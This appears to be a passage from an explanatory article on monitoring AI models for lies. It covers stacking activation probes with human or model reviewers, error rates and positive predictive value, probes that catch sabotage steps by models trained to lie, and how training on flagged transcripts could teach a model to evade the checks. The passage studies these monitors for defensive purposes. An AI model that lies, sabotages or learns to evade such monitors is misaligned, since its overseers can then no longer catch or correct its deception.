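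The developer should also investigate a weighted sample of the transcripts that pass the probe, although only six of the 96,909 that pass in the worked example are deceptive. Adding transcripts from models trained to lie gives a better estimate of sensitivity, at least for lies of that kind.

All of these figures are specific to one model. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for every model they tested, including each version they had trained to lie. The best probe design can also vary between models. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe that caught 73% of sabotage steps on one large model caught 29% on another, where a simpler linear probe caught 46%. The developer should repeat the measurements whenever the monitored model or the reviewer changes, or when users start using the system in a new way. In *From Correlation to Cause*, the internal monitor's false positive rate roughly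 doubled each time the test material changed.

### Acting on a double positive

At a φ of 0.2, there are between ten and eleven false double positives for each true one. Stopping a run after a double positive is therefore worthwhile if catching a lie prevents more than about eleven times the harm that interrupting an honest run causes. Pausing an agent that is about to delete files so that a person can check could easily meet this condition. So could keeping the full record and asking the model the same question again in a new conversation.

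A double positive does not justify announcing that a model has lied, or withdrawing it from use, without other evidence from an investigation. Training the model on the flagged transcripts as examples of lying would be worse, because more than nine in ten of them would be honest. The training might also teach the model to avoid setting off the checks without making it more truthful. If it did, the measured error rates would no longer apply.

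Running imperfect checks in sequence is useful because people cannot read every transcript. Someone reading transcripts at random would have to read about 1,000 to find one lie. Someone reading only the transcripts that both checks flag would have to read about 12, even at a φ of 0.2. No other use of the same reading time is likely to find as many lies, even if the two checks are not independent.

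Two alarms look like confirmation of a lie, and a pass looks like clearance. Like the officials who trusted polygraph passes, an AI developer could overlook the 15 lies in every 100 that the two checks miss. The danger is greatest when the developer multiplies two published error rates and tells staff that 36% of double positives are lies. Nobody would notice the error quickly, because a reviewer who expects lies may see them in ambiguous transcripts.

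Stacking is still useful for deciding which transcripts people read first. To limit the false confidence, the developer can show reviewers the measured positive predictive value (PPV) for the type of transcript they are reading. The developer can also mix in some transcripts that passed both checks, so that reviewers cannot assume every transcript is suspect.
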